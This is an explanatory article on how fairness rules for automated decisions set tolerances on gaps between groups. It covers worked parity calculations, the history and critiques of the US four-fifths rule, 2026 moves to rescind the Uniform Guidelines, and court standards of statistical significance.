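# Approximate fairness: how gaps between groups are bounded and how the limit is chosen

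## What a tolerance on a group gap is

Approximate fairness is a way of judging decisions about people by the size of the gap between different groups' outcomes. When a bank scores loan applicants or an employer screens candidates for interview, the share of men accepted will almost never exactly match the share of women accepted. Most fairness rules therefore allow some gap. The largest gap a rule allows is its tolerance, written as ε (the Greek letter epsilon) in the technical literature.

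In machine learning, the idea goes back at least to 2012. According to *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined parity that year as a difference in outcomes no larger than a threshold fixed in advance. Definitions have multiplied since then, but the size of ε gets less attention, and many papers leave it to the user. *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (2021) is unusual in stating that the level a user picks "has no convincing interpretation".

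### A worked example

Suppose a system selects applicants from two groups, A and B, with 1,000 applicants in each. In group A 600 would succeed, for example by repaying a loan or doing a job well, and in group B 500 would. The share of a group that would succeed is its base rate, which is 0.60 for A and 0.50 for B.

The system has to predict who will succeed. From A it selects 560 people, of whom 480 would succeed and 80 would not. From B it selects 470, of whom 380 would succeed and 90 would not. Every basic measure of group fairness can be calculated from these counts.

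| Measure | Group A | Group B | Gap (points) | Ratio, lower to higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 560/1,000 = 0.56 | 470/1,000 = 0.47 | 9 | 0.84 |
| True positive rate | 480/600 = 0.80 | 380/500 = 0.76 | 4 | 0.95 |
| False positive rate | 80/400 = 0.20 | 90/500 = 0.18 | 2 | 0.90 |
| Correct share of selections | 480/560 = 0.857 | 380/470 = 0.809 | 4.9 | 0.94 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the favorable decision. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires this rate to be equal across groups. An auditor can check this from the decisions alone. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a lending model that approves 40% of the people who share a certain routine of places visited and 60% of everyone else. An auditor could report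 that 20-point gap without knowing who would have repaid.

The other three measures do require that knowledge. The true positive rate is the share of those who would succeed whom the system selects, and the false positive rate is the share of those who would not succeed whom it selects anyway. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) used these rates to define two fairness criteria. Equalized odds requires both rates to be equal across groups. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates, so that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one regardless of group. Computing either rate requires knowing how rejected applicants would have fared, which the example stipulates but a real lender rarely finds out.

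Predictive parity compares, across groups, the share of selected people who turned out to merit selection. *Machine learning fairness notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) lists it among some twenty definitions of fairness. In the example, the share is 85.7% for A and 80.9% for B, so a selected member of B is somewhat more likely to fail than a selected member of A.

### From exact to approximate

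The example violates all four definitions if they require exact equality. A tolerance ε relaxes each definition by allowing a limited gap between the rates it compares. If *h* is the higher of the two groups' rates and *l* is the lower, the difference form requires *h* − *l* ≤ ε, and the ratio form requires *l*/*h* ≥ 1 − ε. Both forms require exact equality when ε is zero.

| Definition | Difference form | Example | Ratio form | Example |
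|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | selection rates at most ε apart | 0.09 | lower selection rate at least 1 − ε of the higher | 0.84 |
| Equal opportunity | true positive rates at most ε apart | 0.04 | lower true positive rate at least 1 − ε of the higher | 0.95 |
| Equalized odds | both error-related gaps at most ε | 0.04 (the larger) | both ratios at least 1 − ε | 0.90 (the smaller) |
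| Predictive parity | correct shares at most ε apart | 0.049 | lower correct share at least 1 − ε of the higher | 0.94 |

The entries for equalized odds follow a convention from Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to an open-source toolkit for measuring fairness. The toolkit computes the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates, then uses the larger. When there are more than two groups, it measures each gap between the highest and lowest rates.

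Two limits that look typical give opposite results for these selection rates. The system passes an 80% ratio limit (ε = 0.2), because 0.47/0.56 is about 0.84. This is the figure in the four-fifths rule, a US screening guideline for employment. The system fails a five-point difference limit (ε = 0.05), because the gap is nine points. It made 470 selections from B. With A's selections held at 560, the ratio limit requires at least 448 from B and the difference limit requires at least 510.

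That disagreement arises partly because one limit is looser than the other. But the two forms also use different units, so the same ε sets a different limit in each. At ε = 0.05, equalized odds passes when the gap is measured as a difference and fails when it is measured as a ratio.

Some systems produce a number, such as a risk score or a salary offer, and leave the cutoff for later. *Testing Fairness with Utility Tradeoffs* (2025) points out that equal selection rates at one cutoff don't guarantee equal rates at another. The tolerance therefore has to cover the whole distribution of scores. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) does this by requiring the Wasserstein distance between every pair of groups' score distributions to be at most ε. In its simplest version, this distance is the smallest average amount by which one group's scores would have to move to match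 the other group's distribution. The tolerance is in the same units as the score, so for salary offers it would be a sum of money.

### Why rules rarely demand exact equality

The definitions describe probabilities, but an auditor sees only a batch of cases. Hardt and colleagues set this problem aside, reasoning that with reasonably balanced groups the rates can be estimated very accurately from the data. A thousand applicants per group is too few for that. If a system selected deserving applicants from A and B at exactly the same rate in the long run, batches of this size would still show a gap of four points or more, in either direction, about one time in nine. Near a limit, one person's outcome can decide whether a system passes. The example meets a five-point tolerance on predictive parity with a gap of 4.9 points, but the gap would have been 5.1 if one of B's 380 successes had been a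 failure. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) accordingly treats perfect equality between two predicted probabilities as often impossible and uses thresholds instead. *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity* (2023) adopts equal opportunity with a small preset ε, partly because procedures that learn from limited data can meet this relaxed criterion with high probability.

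An exact rate can also be impossible to reach because people come in whole numbers. If 501 members of B would succeed, selecting 400 of them gives a true positive rate of 0.7984 and selecting 401 gives 0.8004, so no selection gives exactly 0.80. That difference is negligible, but the effect is larger in a small group. With seven applicants who would succeed, selecting five gives 0.71 and selecting six gives 0.86, and neither is within five points of 0.80. A tolerance that suits thousands of applicants can therefore be impossible to meet for a handful, however careful the decisions.

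To equalize selection rates without selecting fewer people from A, the system would have to select 90 more from B. Of the 530 people it rejected from B, 120 would succeed and 410 would not. If it chose the 90 at random from this group, about 20 would succeed and 70 would fail, and the share of B's selections who would succeed would drop from 81% to about 71%. Choosing them by a decent ranking would do better, though probably not well enough to avoid the problem. Even a system that selected exactly the people who would succeed would not close the gap. It would select 600 from A and 500 from B, leaving a gap of ten percentage points, one more than the flawed system left. Hardt and colleagues made this objection to demographic parity in general, because it rules out the ideal predictor wherever base rates differ, while their own two definitions always allow it.

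### The four choices inside a parity claim

A finding that "the system satisfies parity within tolerance" depends on four choices, and a reader needs to know all four to understand it.

Whether a system passes depends partly on the measure. At a five-point limit, the example fails demographic parity but passes the other three definitions. Choosing a measure also involves a less obvious choice of what to compare each group with. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) compares a group with a reference value, which for demographic parity is the selection rate of the whole population. In the example that rate is 0.515. Group A is 4.5 points above it and group B is 4.5 points below, so the system passes a five-point limit, although it fails if the auditor compares A directly with B. The two comparisons can give different results only when there is a tolerance, because at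 exact equality they are the same condition.

Whoever sets the tolerance must also choose between a difference and a ratio. In *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024) prefer the ratio unless there is a reason to use the difference in a particular application. The choice can also affect which groups the limit protects. Makhlouf and colleagues note that an absolute difference does not show which group is worse off, whereas the 80% condition in its usual form protects only one designated group.

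The size of the tolerance is the choice with the least theory behind it. Luo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, a survey that sorts the literature by this very idea, define tolerance as "the degree to which variations in fairness outcomes are acceptable" and distinguish three levels of it:

- **Legal:** zero tolerance, for discrimination that statutes forbid. Their examples include Amazon's recruitment system, which favored male candidates.
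- **Ethical:** limited tolerance, for conduct that no clear law yet covers, such as pricing algorithms that learn to collude.
- **Personal:** flexible tolerance, for matters of taste. One user minds a recommender that keeps pushing popular items and another does not.

This helps clarify who has standing to object, but it attaches no number to any level. Luo and colleagues extend the zero limit to indirect discrimination, where a neutral-looking practice falls harder on one group, but the four-fifths rule comes from the same area of law and allows some gaps. The two positions are consistent only if the zero limit applies to discrimination itself and the gap counts as evidence of it. Fairlearn's guide describes the legal position in roughly this way: a shortfall under the rule can support an initial case, but the causal link still needs proof. Not all the methods in the survey's legal chapter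 aim for zero in practice. One of them, a "random repair" of the data, accepts a limited loss of information in return for a certain amount of fairness.

Asking the people concerned does not settle the number either. In *I think this is fair* (2025), participants who set their own thresholds consistently chose strict ones but disagreed on the values. According to the study, a threshold of, say, 10% may also mean different things on different fairness metrics, so tolerances may not be directly comparable across metrics.

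The last choice is how much evidence to require. Tang and colleagues distinguish a gap that is statistically detectable from one that is larger than the tolerance, and they argue that the burden of proof should depend on the purpose of the audit. An auditor who certifies a violation that carries penalties should guard against false accusations, while one who screens for early signs of trouble should worry more about missing something and can accept more false alarms. By the usual normal approximation, the true gap in selection rates in the example is above 5.3 points with 95% confidence, but only above 3.8 points with 99% confidence. So even with the measure, the form and the five-point tolerance settled, the system is in proven violation at the 95% level but not at the 99% level.

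There are five main competing ways to set the tolerance. A regulator can fix one ratio for every case, which is how people often use the four-fifths rule. Courts and auditors can ask whether a gap is bigger than chance would produce, and treat smaller ones as no gap. Designers tend to look at how much usefulness the system would lose if they closed the gap. *Testing Fairness with Utility Tradeoffs* takes this view and argues that absolute fairness is nearly always impossible once usefulness counts, so it leaves practitioners to tune ε to the application. *When fairness metrics fail* (2024) argues that designers should look at how much decisions benefit or harm each group, since a system can meet both demographic parity and equalized odds and still be unfair. A single field, such as employment testing or lending, can also set its own limit for the decisions its practitioners make.

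## The four-fifths rule as a fixed limit

The four-fifths rule in US employment law is the best-known example of a regulator fixing one ratio for every case. A hiring practice draws official attention when any group's selection rate falls below 80% of the highest group rate.

Because the limit is fixed and public, employers know it before they hire anyone, and neither they nor the agency can pick a more convenient one after seeing the results. Checking it takes only four counts, the applicants and the selections in each of the two groups, so a small firm can do it without a statistician.

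Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, also consider it an advantage that the check needs no outcome records, because such records can reflect past discrimination. Suppose a firm's managers have underrated women for years. A model trained on their ratings will underrate women too, and it will look accurate when the developer tests it against those ratings. Comparing the rates at which the model selects men and women will still reveal the gap between them.

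A fixed limit is easiest to justify when falling below it only starts an inquiry. A crude screen is acceptable if a false alarm means the employer has to explain the gap rather than face a penalty. The federal agencies that adopted the 80% figure intended it as this kind of screen.

### From California to the federal guidelines

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employment discrimination but left the status of pre-employment tests unclear. Many tests applied the same standard to everyone but screened out far more Black applicants than white ones. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court considered an employer that required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test, neither of which had much to do with performance in the jobs. The ruling established the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because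 of its unequal effect, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate.

After *Griggs*, employers and agencies needed a way to tell which differences were large enough to require a justification. The 80% figure came from California, where the Fair Employment Practice Commission set up a technical committee on testing in 1971. The state guidelines that followed in 1972 used 80% as the threshold for "adverse impact", meaning a substantially worse selection rate for one group.

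Federal agencies had separate and inconsistent guidelines on testing at the time. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, agreed on a common text with the Civil Service Commission, the Department of Labor and the Department of Justice. The four agencies published it as EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978).

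Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer whose selection procedure has an adverse impact must validate the procedure, which means showing through a technical study that it relates to the job. If there is no adverse impact, the agencies don't require a study. The agencies announced that they would generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it was below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, but generally not if it was above four-fifths.

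The agencies adopted the four-fifths rule for administrative reasons. According to Raghavan and Kim, they called it a "rule of thumb" and a "practical device" for directing their attention to "serious discrepancies" in hiring and promotion, and said it was not meant to resolve individual complaints. These are good reasons to set a threshold, but they would support 75% or 85% as well as 80%.

The agencies also included exceptions in the same paragraph as the four-fifths figure. A difference within the limit can still count as adverse impact if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A difference beyond the limit may not count if it is "based on small numbers" and not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the pool of applicants unusual.

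Raghavan and Kim show why the exception for small numbers matters. In their example, two firms each select 30% of men and 20% of women, a ratio of 0.67. One has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has 10, so the small firm hires three men and two women. If it hired one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would still be 0.67, but men would be the disadvantaged group.

Courts have been even more cautious with the figure than the agencies. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court said the rule had not provided "more than a rule of thumb for the courts". A plaintiff in a disparate-impact case must begin with statistical evidence, and judges mostly look to significance tests for it. A ratio below 0.80 may be enough to start a case, but a higher ratio doesn't clear the employer. Starting a case doesn't prove a violation, because the employer can still show that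 the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff can answer by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative.

### How a screen became a definition

Computer scientists looking for a legal standard of fairness found the 80% figure and turned it into a formula. Michael Feldman and colleagues did this in 2015, in a paper on certifying and removing disparate impact. By their definition, a data set has disparate impact if

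Pr(favorable outcome | minority group) / Pr(favorable outcome | majority group) ≤ 0.8.

The formula became known as the "disparate impact" metric. Other researchers generalized it into the p%-rule, a limit on the ratio between selection rates in which the user chooses the percentage p. Software packages then added default limits. The open-source package fairmodels, for example, applies a ratio of 0.8 to five measures, including true positive rates and false positive rates, neither of which appears in the Uniform Guidelines. Raghavan and Kim report that some vendors of predictive tools for lending, housing, employment and criminal law enforcement also cite the four-fifths rule as a measure of legal compliance.

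Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, argue that this translation went wrong. They say "disparate impact" now has three meanings: a body of law, a finding by a court or regulator that someone broke that law, and a ratio that anyone can compute from a spreadsheet. In their view, the field treats the ratio as if it could substitute for the other two. They reconstruct the steps that led from the regulation to the formula.

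| Uniform Guidelines | Disparate impact metric | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies will generally treat a low ratio as evidence | A low ratio defines disparate impact | A reason to look further becomes a verdict |
| Selection for jobs | Any favorable outcome | The same number applies to loans or housing |
| Race, sex or ethnic group | Any protected attribute with two values | Everyone has to fit one of two categories |
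| Comparison with the group that has the highest rate | Comparison with the majority group | A shortfall for the majority goes unnoticed |

Watkins and colleagues consider the extension from jobs to other favorable outcomes a correct generalization and the other three changes errors. Changing the comparison group can reverse the result. If an employer selects 40% of the majority and 56% of a minority, the ratio under the Guidelines is 40/56, or 0.71, which is below the 0.80 threshold, while the ratio under the metric is 56/40, or 1.4, which passes. A smaller discrepancy is that a ratio of exactly 0.80 passes under the Guidelines but fails under the metric.

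They also note that the metric gives a different value if the user swaps favorable and unfavorable outcomes. If an employer accepts 90% of one group and 73% of another, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.81, but the ratio of rejection rates (10% and 27%) is 0.37. The decisions are the same in both calculations, so somebody has to decide which outcome counts as favorable. That choice is obvious for a job offer but less obvious for a referral to extra monitoring.

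Watkins and colleagues object more broadly to everything the formula leaves out. To decide whether the hiring of firefighters for Brooklyn has a disparate impact on women, an investigator first has to choose a comparison population, either that of Brooklyn, which the firefighters serve, or that of New York City, where they come from. Courts have thrown out some cases because the plaintiff chose too broad a population, but have accepted general population figures in others. The investigator then has to choose a statistical test and consider the employer's justification. Watkins and colleagues conclude that the metric is irrelevant to a legal finding.

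That conclusion may be slightly too strong, because some courts have accepted a ratio below four-fifths as enough to start a case. But the metric still can't establish a violation or rule one out. This argument applies less to a developer who makes no legal claim and thinks 0.8 is a reasonable limit. Such a developer needs to know whether 0.8 works as a standard of fairness.

Raghavan and Kim give one reason to doubt that it does. They compare an employer who hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants with an employer who hires 90% and 73%. The first has a ratio of 0.75 and fails, while the second has a ratio of 0.81 and passes. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the employer who fails has hired five fewer Black applicants than white ones, and the employer who passes has hired 170 fewer. The first is not obviously the greater threat to equal opportunity. An official applying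 the full text of the Guidelines could correctly treat the difference of five as chance and the difference of 170 as significant, but software that applies the four-fifths threshold without the exceptions can't make either judgment.

### Building a model to pass the test

Raghavan and Kim's main argument is that developers apply the ratio at a different stage than courts and agencies do. A court or agency applies it to decisions an employer has already made, to find out whether a practice needs explaining. A developer who uses it as a fairness metric applies it before there are any decisions, as a target. The developer has the learning algorithm find the most accurate model whose ratio of selection rates is at least four-fifths, rather than simply the most accurate model. Because the model was chosen to meet the ratio, a good ratio is no longer independent evidence that the process treats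 people well.

Commercial developers often reach the same result by hand. They build a model, test its selection rates, remove the data attributes that contribute to any significant gap, and repeat until the model passes. Firms describe this as a good-faith effort to avoid discrimination. Raghavan and Kim think it may also be a way to avoid lawsuits, since a plaintiff will struggle to start a case against a model that passes the tests a court is likely to use.

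Suppose the applicants and A's selections are the same as in the earlier example, but the system selects only 400 people from B, including 340 who would succeed. The selection rates are 0.56 for A and 0.40 for B, so the ratio is 0.71. The 80% limit requires 448 selections from B, and the system can meet it by adding any 48 of the remaining applicants from B, whether or not they would succeed.

| Change | Ratio of selection rates | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B | Share of B's selections who would succeed |
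|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Add 48 from B who would succeed | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Add 48 from B's rejected applicants at random | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Add 48 from B who would fail | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Drop 60 from A's selections at random | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

All four changes produce the same ratio. The first is a real improvement because it adds 48 good candidates whom the system had missed and nearly closes the gap in true positive rates. Adding 48 people who would fail leaves that gap at 12 points and harms them if failure means a default or a dismissal. It also gives the employer apparent evidence that B's members are worse at the job. Dropping people from A helps nobody in B.

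An algorithm that maximizes accuracy under the constraint would take the next 48 candidates in its own ranking, not deliberately pick the 48 worst. If the ranking is good, most of them should be reasonable choices. But if the model ranks members of B badly, perhaps because it learned from few examples of them, its next 48 choices might be little better than random. This would not change the ratio, which depends only on who was selected and which group they belong to. Raghavan and Kim point out that a model that makes random predictions for both groups would pass.

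The developer can also meet the limit without changing the model. Developers choose the data for testing a system before it goes into use, and Raghavan and Kim warn that a firm can add more well-qualified members of the group with the lower selection rate. In the example, the firm could add 87 applicants from B whom the model would select to the test file. B's rate in the file would rise from 400 out of 1,000 to 487 out of 1,087, or 44.8%, and the ratio would reach 0.80, but real applicants would face the same system as before. A regulator can't easily prevent this by holding a standard data set, because firms' models need different inputs, such as video interviews or answers to a questionnaire.

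Even an honest developer can't certify that a model passes in general, because a model that passes on applicants in New York may fail in Atlanta or Phoenix, or in New York a few years later. Sometimes it is also unclear who counts as an applicant. If software searches a jobs platform and recommends ten people to a recruiter, nobody has applied, so the pool could be everyone on the platform, everyone in the industry or everyone with suitable qualifications. Each choice gives a different ratio.

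If a system produces scores, a vendor can also test it at the one cutoff where the selection rates look equal, even though the scores strongly favor one group. If the employer then interviews people in order of their scores, the passing result applies to a cutoff the employer never used.

Industrial psychologists have long checked their tests against the ratio before using them. Raghavan and Kim distinguish this practice from an automated search. A psychologist weighs a test's validity against its adverse impact, then decides whether to adjust the test or try another. In an automated search, the tradeoff between the two is fixed in advance, and the developer may never learn which other models were available. The search also won't account for anything the developer cares about but left out of the instructions, such as not relying heavily on where a candidate went to school.

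### The remedies Raghavan and Kim propose

Raghavan and Kim would keep comparisons of selection rates in audits, partly because these comparisons push firms to look for equally accurate models with smaller gaps. They would also add three measures that a developer can compute before deployment, when the data still include the true outcomes.

Firms should first report predictive validity, which is how well the model predicts the outcome at the cutoff the employer will use. They should then report it separately for each group, a comparison known as differential validity, because a model can select two groups at equal rates and be much less accurate for one of them. In the example, this comparison would distinguish the system that added 48 good candidates, with true positive rates of 0.80 and 0.78, from the one that added 48 bad ones, with rates of 0.80 and 0.68. The third measure, subgroup calibration,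 applies to scores. If the model gives a group of men and a group of women the same 70% chance of staying two years, the share who do stay should be about the same in both.

All three depend on outcome records, so they can be distorted by bias in managers' ratings, which selection rates avoid. Raghavan and Kim therefore want firms to document how they defined success and where the data came from. They also suggest checking whether the best predictive models for different groups differ sharply, which can be a sign that similar people received different ratings. They acknowledge that no technical method will catch all such bias.

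Their last recommendation is that passing an audit should give a firm no immunity from later legal claims. If it did, firms would have a strong reason to choose the test data that give the best result. New York City's law on hiring audits already leaves such claims open.

These proposals would make the tricks in the example much harder to hide. But Raghavan and Kim don't specify an acceptable gap for differential validity or calibration, so an employer would know what to report without knowing what was good enough. That loses much of the predictability that made a single number attractive.

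### The law in 2026

The federal government is now withdrawing from the Uniform Guidelines for a different reason. In February 2026 Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, asked the Justice Department whether the agency's approach to disparate impact was constitutional. On June 9 the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which issues legal opinions for the executive branch, concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the approach was unconstitutional.

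The office argues that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment and has never guaranteed equal results. It reasons that nearly every job requirement affects groups unequally, so an employer who may be liable for the effect alone has a reason to adjust its decisions by race until the gap is small enough to avoid liability. The office concludes that the government may not press employers to discriminate by race, because it may not do so itself.

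The office's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, gave a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others. The city could use the results and risk a disparate-impact claim, or discard them and deny promotions to people who had earned them. It discarded them, and the Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII. In 2015, the Court allowed disparate-impact claims in housing but warned that without safeguards defendants might adopt racial quotas.

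The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact only as a means of exposing practices that are likely to reflect intentional discrimination. It sets three conditions:

- Employers need show only that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose, and the office presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are job-related.
- Plaintiffs must prove that the specific practice caused the gap.
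- Plaintiffs must also identify an alternative that works equally well and has less disparate impact.

In its opinion, the office objects to the duty that the four-fifths ratio triggers, but never mentions the ratio itself. It counts 34 "essential" documentation requirements for one type of validation study, 25 for another and 19 for a third, and argues that such burdens push employers towards racial balancing. If tests are presumed to be job-related, as the office maintains, an employer with a ratio of 0.71 has to do very little.

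Defenders of the doctrine reply that the Guidelines do not require equal selection rates, and that an employer may keep a validated test however low the ratio is. They add that the city lost in *Ricci*, so an employer who balances by race without strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable is already breaking the law. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that the case still shows the pressure on employers to balance by race.

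Another reply is that a hiring model can produce a large gap without anyone at the firm intending it, and a doctrine based on likely intent would tend to miss such a case. Kalpana Kotagal, the only EEOC commissioner appointed by a Democrat, made a related point about the agency's new enforcement plan, which ends investigations based on disparate impact. According to *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a commentary by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, she objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain "inherent biases".

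SIOP (2025), the professional society of industrial psychologists, opposes rescinding the Guidelines on practical grounds. In a policy brief, it warns that without a common framework, "merit" can mean whatever an individual manager believes it to mean. It also cites research that well-designed, validated selection procedures can raise productivity by 20% to 50%. But that research supports validating tests, which employers could still do without the Guidelines.

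The dispute over incentives is partly factual, and the Office of Legal Counsel gives no figures on how often employers respond to the Guidelines by balancing. Raghavan and Kim support part of the office's premise. They also observe that validation is complex and costly, that employers try hard to avoid triggering it, and that developers rebuild models until the selection rates pass. But they want more evidence about whether a model predicts well for each group, whereas the office wants to ask employers for less.

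The opinion does not change the statute. Congress wrote the disparate-impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991, and private plaintiffs can still sue under it. According to Crowell's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, the opinion lacks the force of law and employers can still face disparate-impact claims.

The EEOC is withdrawing the Guidelines through a separate process, which it has split into two actions. As the law firm Ogletree explains, one would rescind the interpretive parts, including the validation framework. The agency's July 2026 agenda lists this action as a final rule, projected to be published in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027. The other would rescind the recordkeeping requirements and is only a proposal, which must first go through public comment. The split reflects a limit on the agency's power. The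 EEOC acknowledges in its 2026 regulatory plan that Title VII lets it issue binding rules only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting, so the 80% figure was never a binding rule.

In October 2026, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC had sent the rescission of its decades-old hiring guidelines, which appear to be the Uniform Guidelines, to the White House for review. The rescission was not yet final, because review comes before publication, and no final rule had been found by early December. On July 6, the EEOC published a different completed rescission, which withdrew its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action.

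Other agencies have their own copies of the Uniform Guidelines, and according to the EEOC's agenda, its action would not affect how they apply them. The Labor Department's copy, *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, was still in the federal government's online code of regulations in mid-June 2026. On July 31, the Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for federal hiring, issued an interim final rule that removes references to the Guidelines from its own regulations, citing the Justice Department's opinion.

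Rescission would probably leave private employers with less certainty and much the same legal exposure. Ogletree notes that employers would lose an accepted method of defending a test but could still be held liable, and that courts might keep using the Guidelines' validation principles anyway. The recordkeeping proposal could affect the four-fifths ratio more, because it would end the duty to keep records that allow analysis by race, sex and ethnicity, and nobody can calculate a selection rate for each group without those counts. Some states and cities are moving the other way by expanding pay reporting and requiring bias audits for automated hiring tools.

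European law doesn't provide a number to replace the four-fifths rule. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include hiring software, to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take steps against them, but it sets no minimum ratio or maximum gap.

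## Statistical evidence as the limit

Courts and auditors often disregard a gap unless chance is an unlikely explanation for it. The limit is then roughly the largest gap that chance could plausibly produce, so it shrinks as the number of decisions grows.

### Two or three standard deviations

US courts usually use a standard that comes from a case about jury selection. Rodrigo Partida, who was convicted by a jury in Hidalgo County, Texas, argued that the county had discriminated against Mexican-Americans in choosing the grand jury that indicted him. Mexican-Americans made up 79.1% of the county's population, but only 39% (339 of 870) of the people it summoned for grand jury service over 11 years.

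In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court compared this count with what a random drawing would give, which is about 870 × 0.791 = 688 Mexican-Americans. The number would vary from one drawing to the next. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of that variation, is

√(870 × 0.791 × 0.209) ≈ 12.

The shortfall of 349 people was therefore about 29 standard deviations, and the Court put the probability of a shortfall that large at less than 1 in 10^140. In a footnote, it said that for samples this large, a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the drawing was random.

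Ruling out chance did not show why the county summoned so few Mexican-Americans. Justice Powell, dissenting, pointed out that three of the five commissioners who chose the prospective jurors were Mexican-American, and thought it improbable that they had discriminated against their own group. The majority held that the numbers, together with a procedure that left much to the commissioners' judgment, were enough to require an explanation from Texas, which had not offered one.

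The U.S. Supreme Court cited the same footnote a few months later in an employment case, *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977). The federal government had accused the district, in suburban St. Louis, of discriminating against Black teachers. Over two years the district hired 405 teachers, 15 of them Black. In St. Louis County without the city, 5.7% of teachers were Black, so random hiring would have produced about 23 Black teachers, and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations. With the city included, 15.4% of teachers were Black, the expected number was 62, and the shortfall was more than six standard deviations. The Court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide which labor market was the right comparison.

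The Court also warned that statistical proof doesn't always need precise calculations of significance. Justice Brennan added in a concurrence that even the comparison with an expected 23 Black teachers could not help the district rebut the government's case. Hiring only 15 may be weak evidence of discrimination, but it isn't evidence of fairness. In dissent, Justice Stevens reported a calculation by one of his law clerks that random hiring would produce a disparity this large only about 5% of the time.

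### The same gap at two sample sizes

Most federal courts have since settled on 1.96 standard deviations, which corresponds to a p-value of 5%. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if both groups had the same chance. People often mistake it for the probability that the gap arose by chance, which also depends on how likely discrimination was to begin with.

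In the running example, the system selects 56% of group A and 47% of group B. The standard error, which is the standard deviation of the estimated gap, is

√(0.56 × 0.44/n + 0.47 × 0.53/n),

where n is the number of applicants in each group. With 1,000 applicants per group, this comes to 2.2 percentage points. The nine-point gap is about 4.0 standard errors from zero (z ≈ 4.0), and equal treatment would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 times. With 100 applicants per group, the standard error is 7.0 points, z is about 1.3, and equal treatment would produce such a gap about one time in five.

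So a court would see strong evidence in the first case and almost none in the second, although the selection rates are the same. The nine-point gap becomes significant at about 240 applicants per group. A small employer could maintain a gap of this size for years without failing the test, while a hiring platform with 100,000 applicants per group would fail with a gap of half a point. An employer who wants to pass also has a reason to keep few records.

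### A significant gap of one percentage point

The First Circuit faced the opposite problem, a gap that was clearly not due to chance but not large, in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014). From 1999, the Boston Police Department tested its officers' hair for drugs every year. Ten Black plaintiffs, most of them officers the department had fired after positive cocaine tests, denied using the drug and argued that the test tended to give false positives on types of hair common among Black people.

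Over eight years, 55 of 4,222 tests of Black officers and cadets were positive, or 1.3%. For white officers and cadets, 30 of about 10,800 were positive, or just under 0.3%. The gap was one percentage point, or 7.14 standard deviations by the department's own calculations. The pass rates were 98.7% and 99.7%, a ratio of 0.99, well above the four-fifths threshold. The department argued that a gap has to be "practically significant" as well as statistically significant, and that this one was too small.

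The First Circuit took the argument seriously. It noted that getting tails on 50.1% of a million coin tosses is a statistically significant departure from an even split, though the difference is only one toss in a thousand. It also accepted that a very small gap is less likely to reflect a hidden intent to discriminate, and that an employer who tries to remove such a gap can't be confident that a replacement practice will do better.

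But the court refused to require practical significance, because it could find no way to define it. Statisticians had no generally accepted test, which would leave judges with a "know-it-when-you-see-it standard". The four-fifths rule could not fill the gap, since a police department could pass it after firing 90 of its 500 Black officers and none of its 1,200 white ones. The court also doubted that any single measure of size could work, because a difference's importance depends on what happens to the people affected. A small increase in a drug's mild side effects might be acceptable when the same increase in deaths would not be, and in this case officers were fired as illegal drug users.

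The court thought other parts of the law would deal with most trivial gaps. A small gap becomes statistically significant only in a large sample, which plaintiffs often don't have. Even then, the employer has the business-necessity defense. When the original gap is small, plaintiffs will also usually need a lot of data to prove that an alternative practice has a smaller effect. In 2016 the First Circuit described its earlier ruling as settling only the first of three steps. According to *Case Alleging That Hair Follicle Drug Testing Has Disparate Impact on African-Americans*, a summary by the law firm Jackson Lewis, the court let the case continue because a jury could find that random urine tests after a positive hair test would have met the department's needs.

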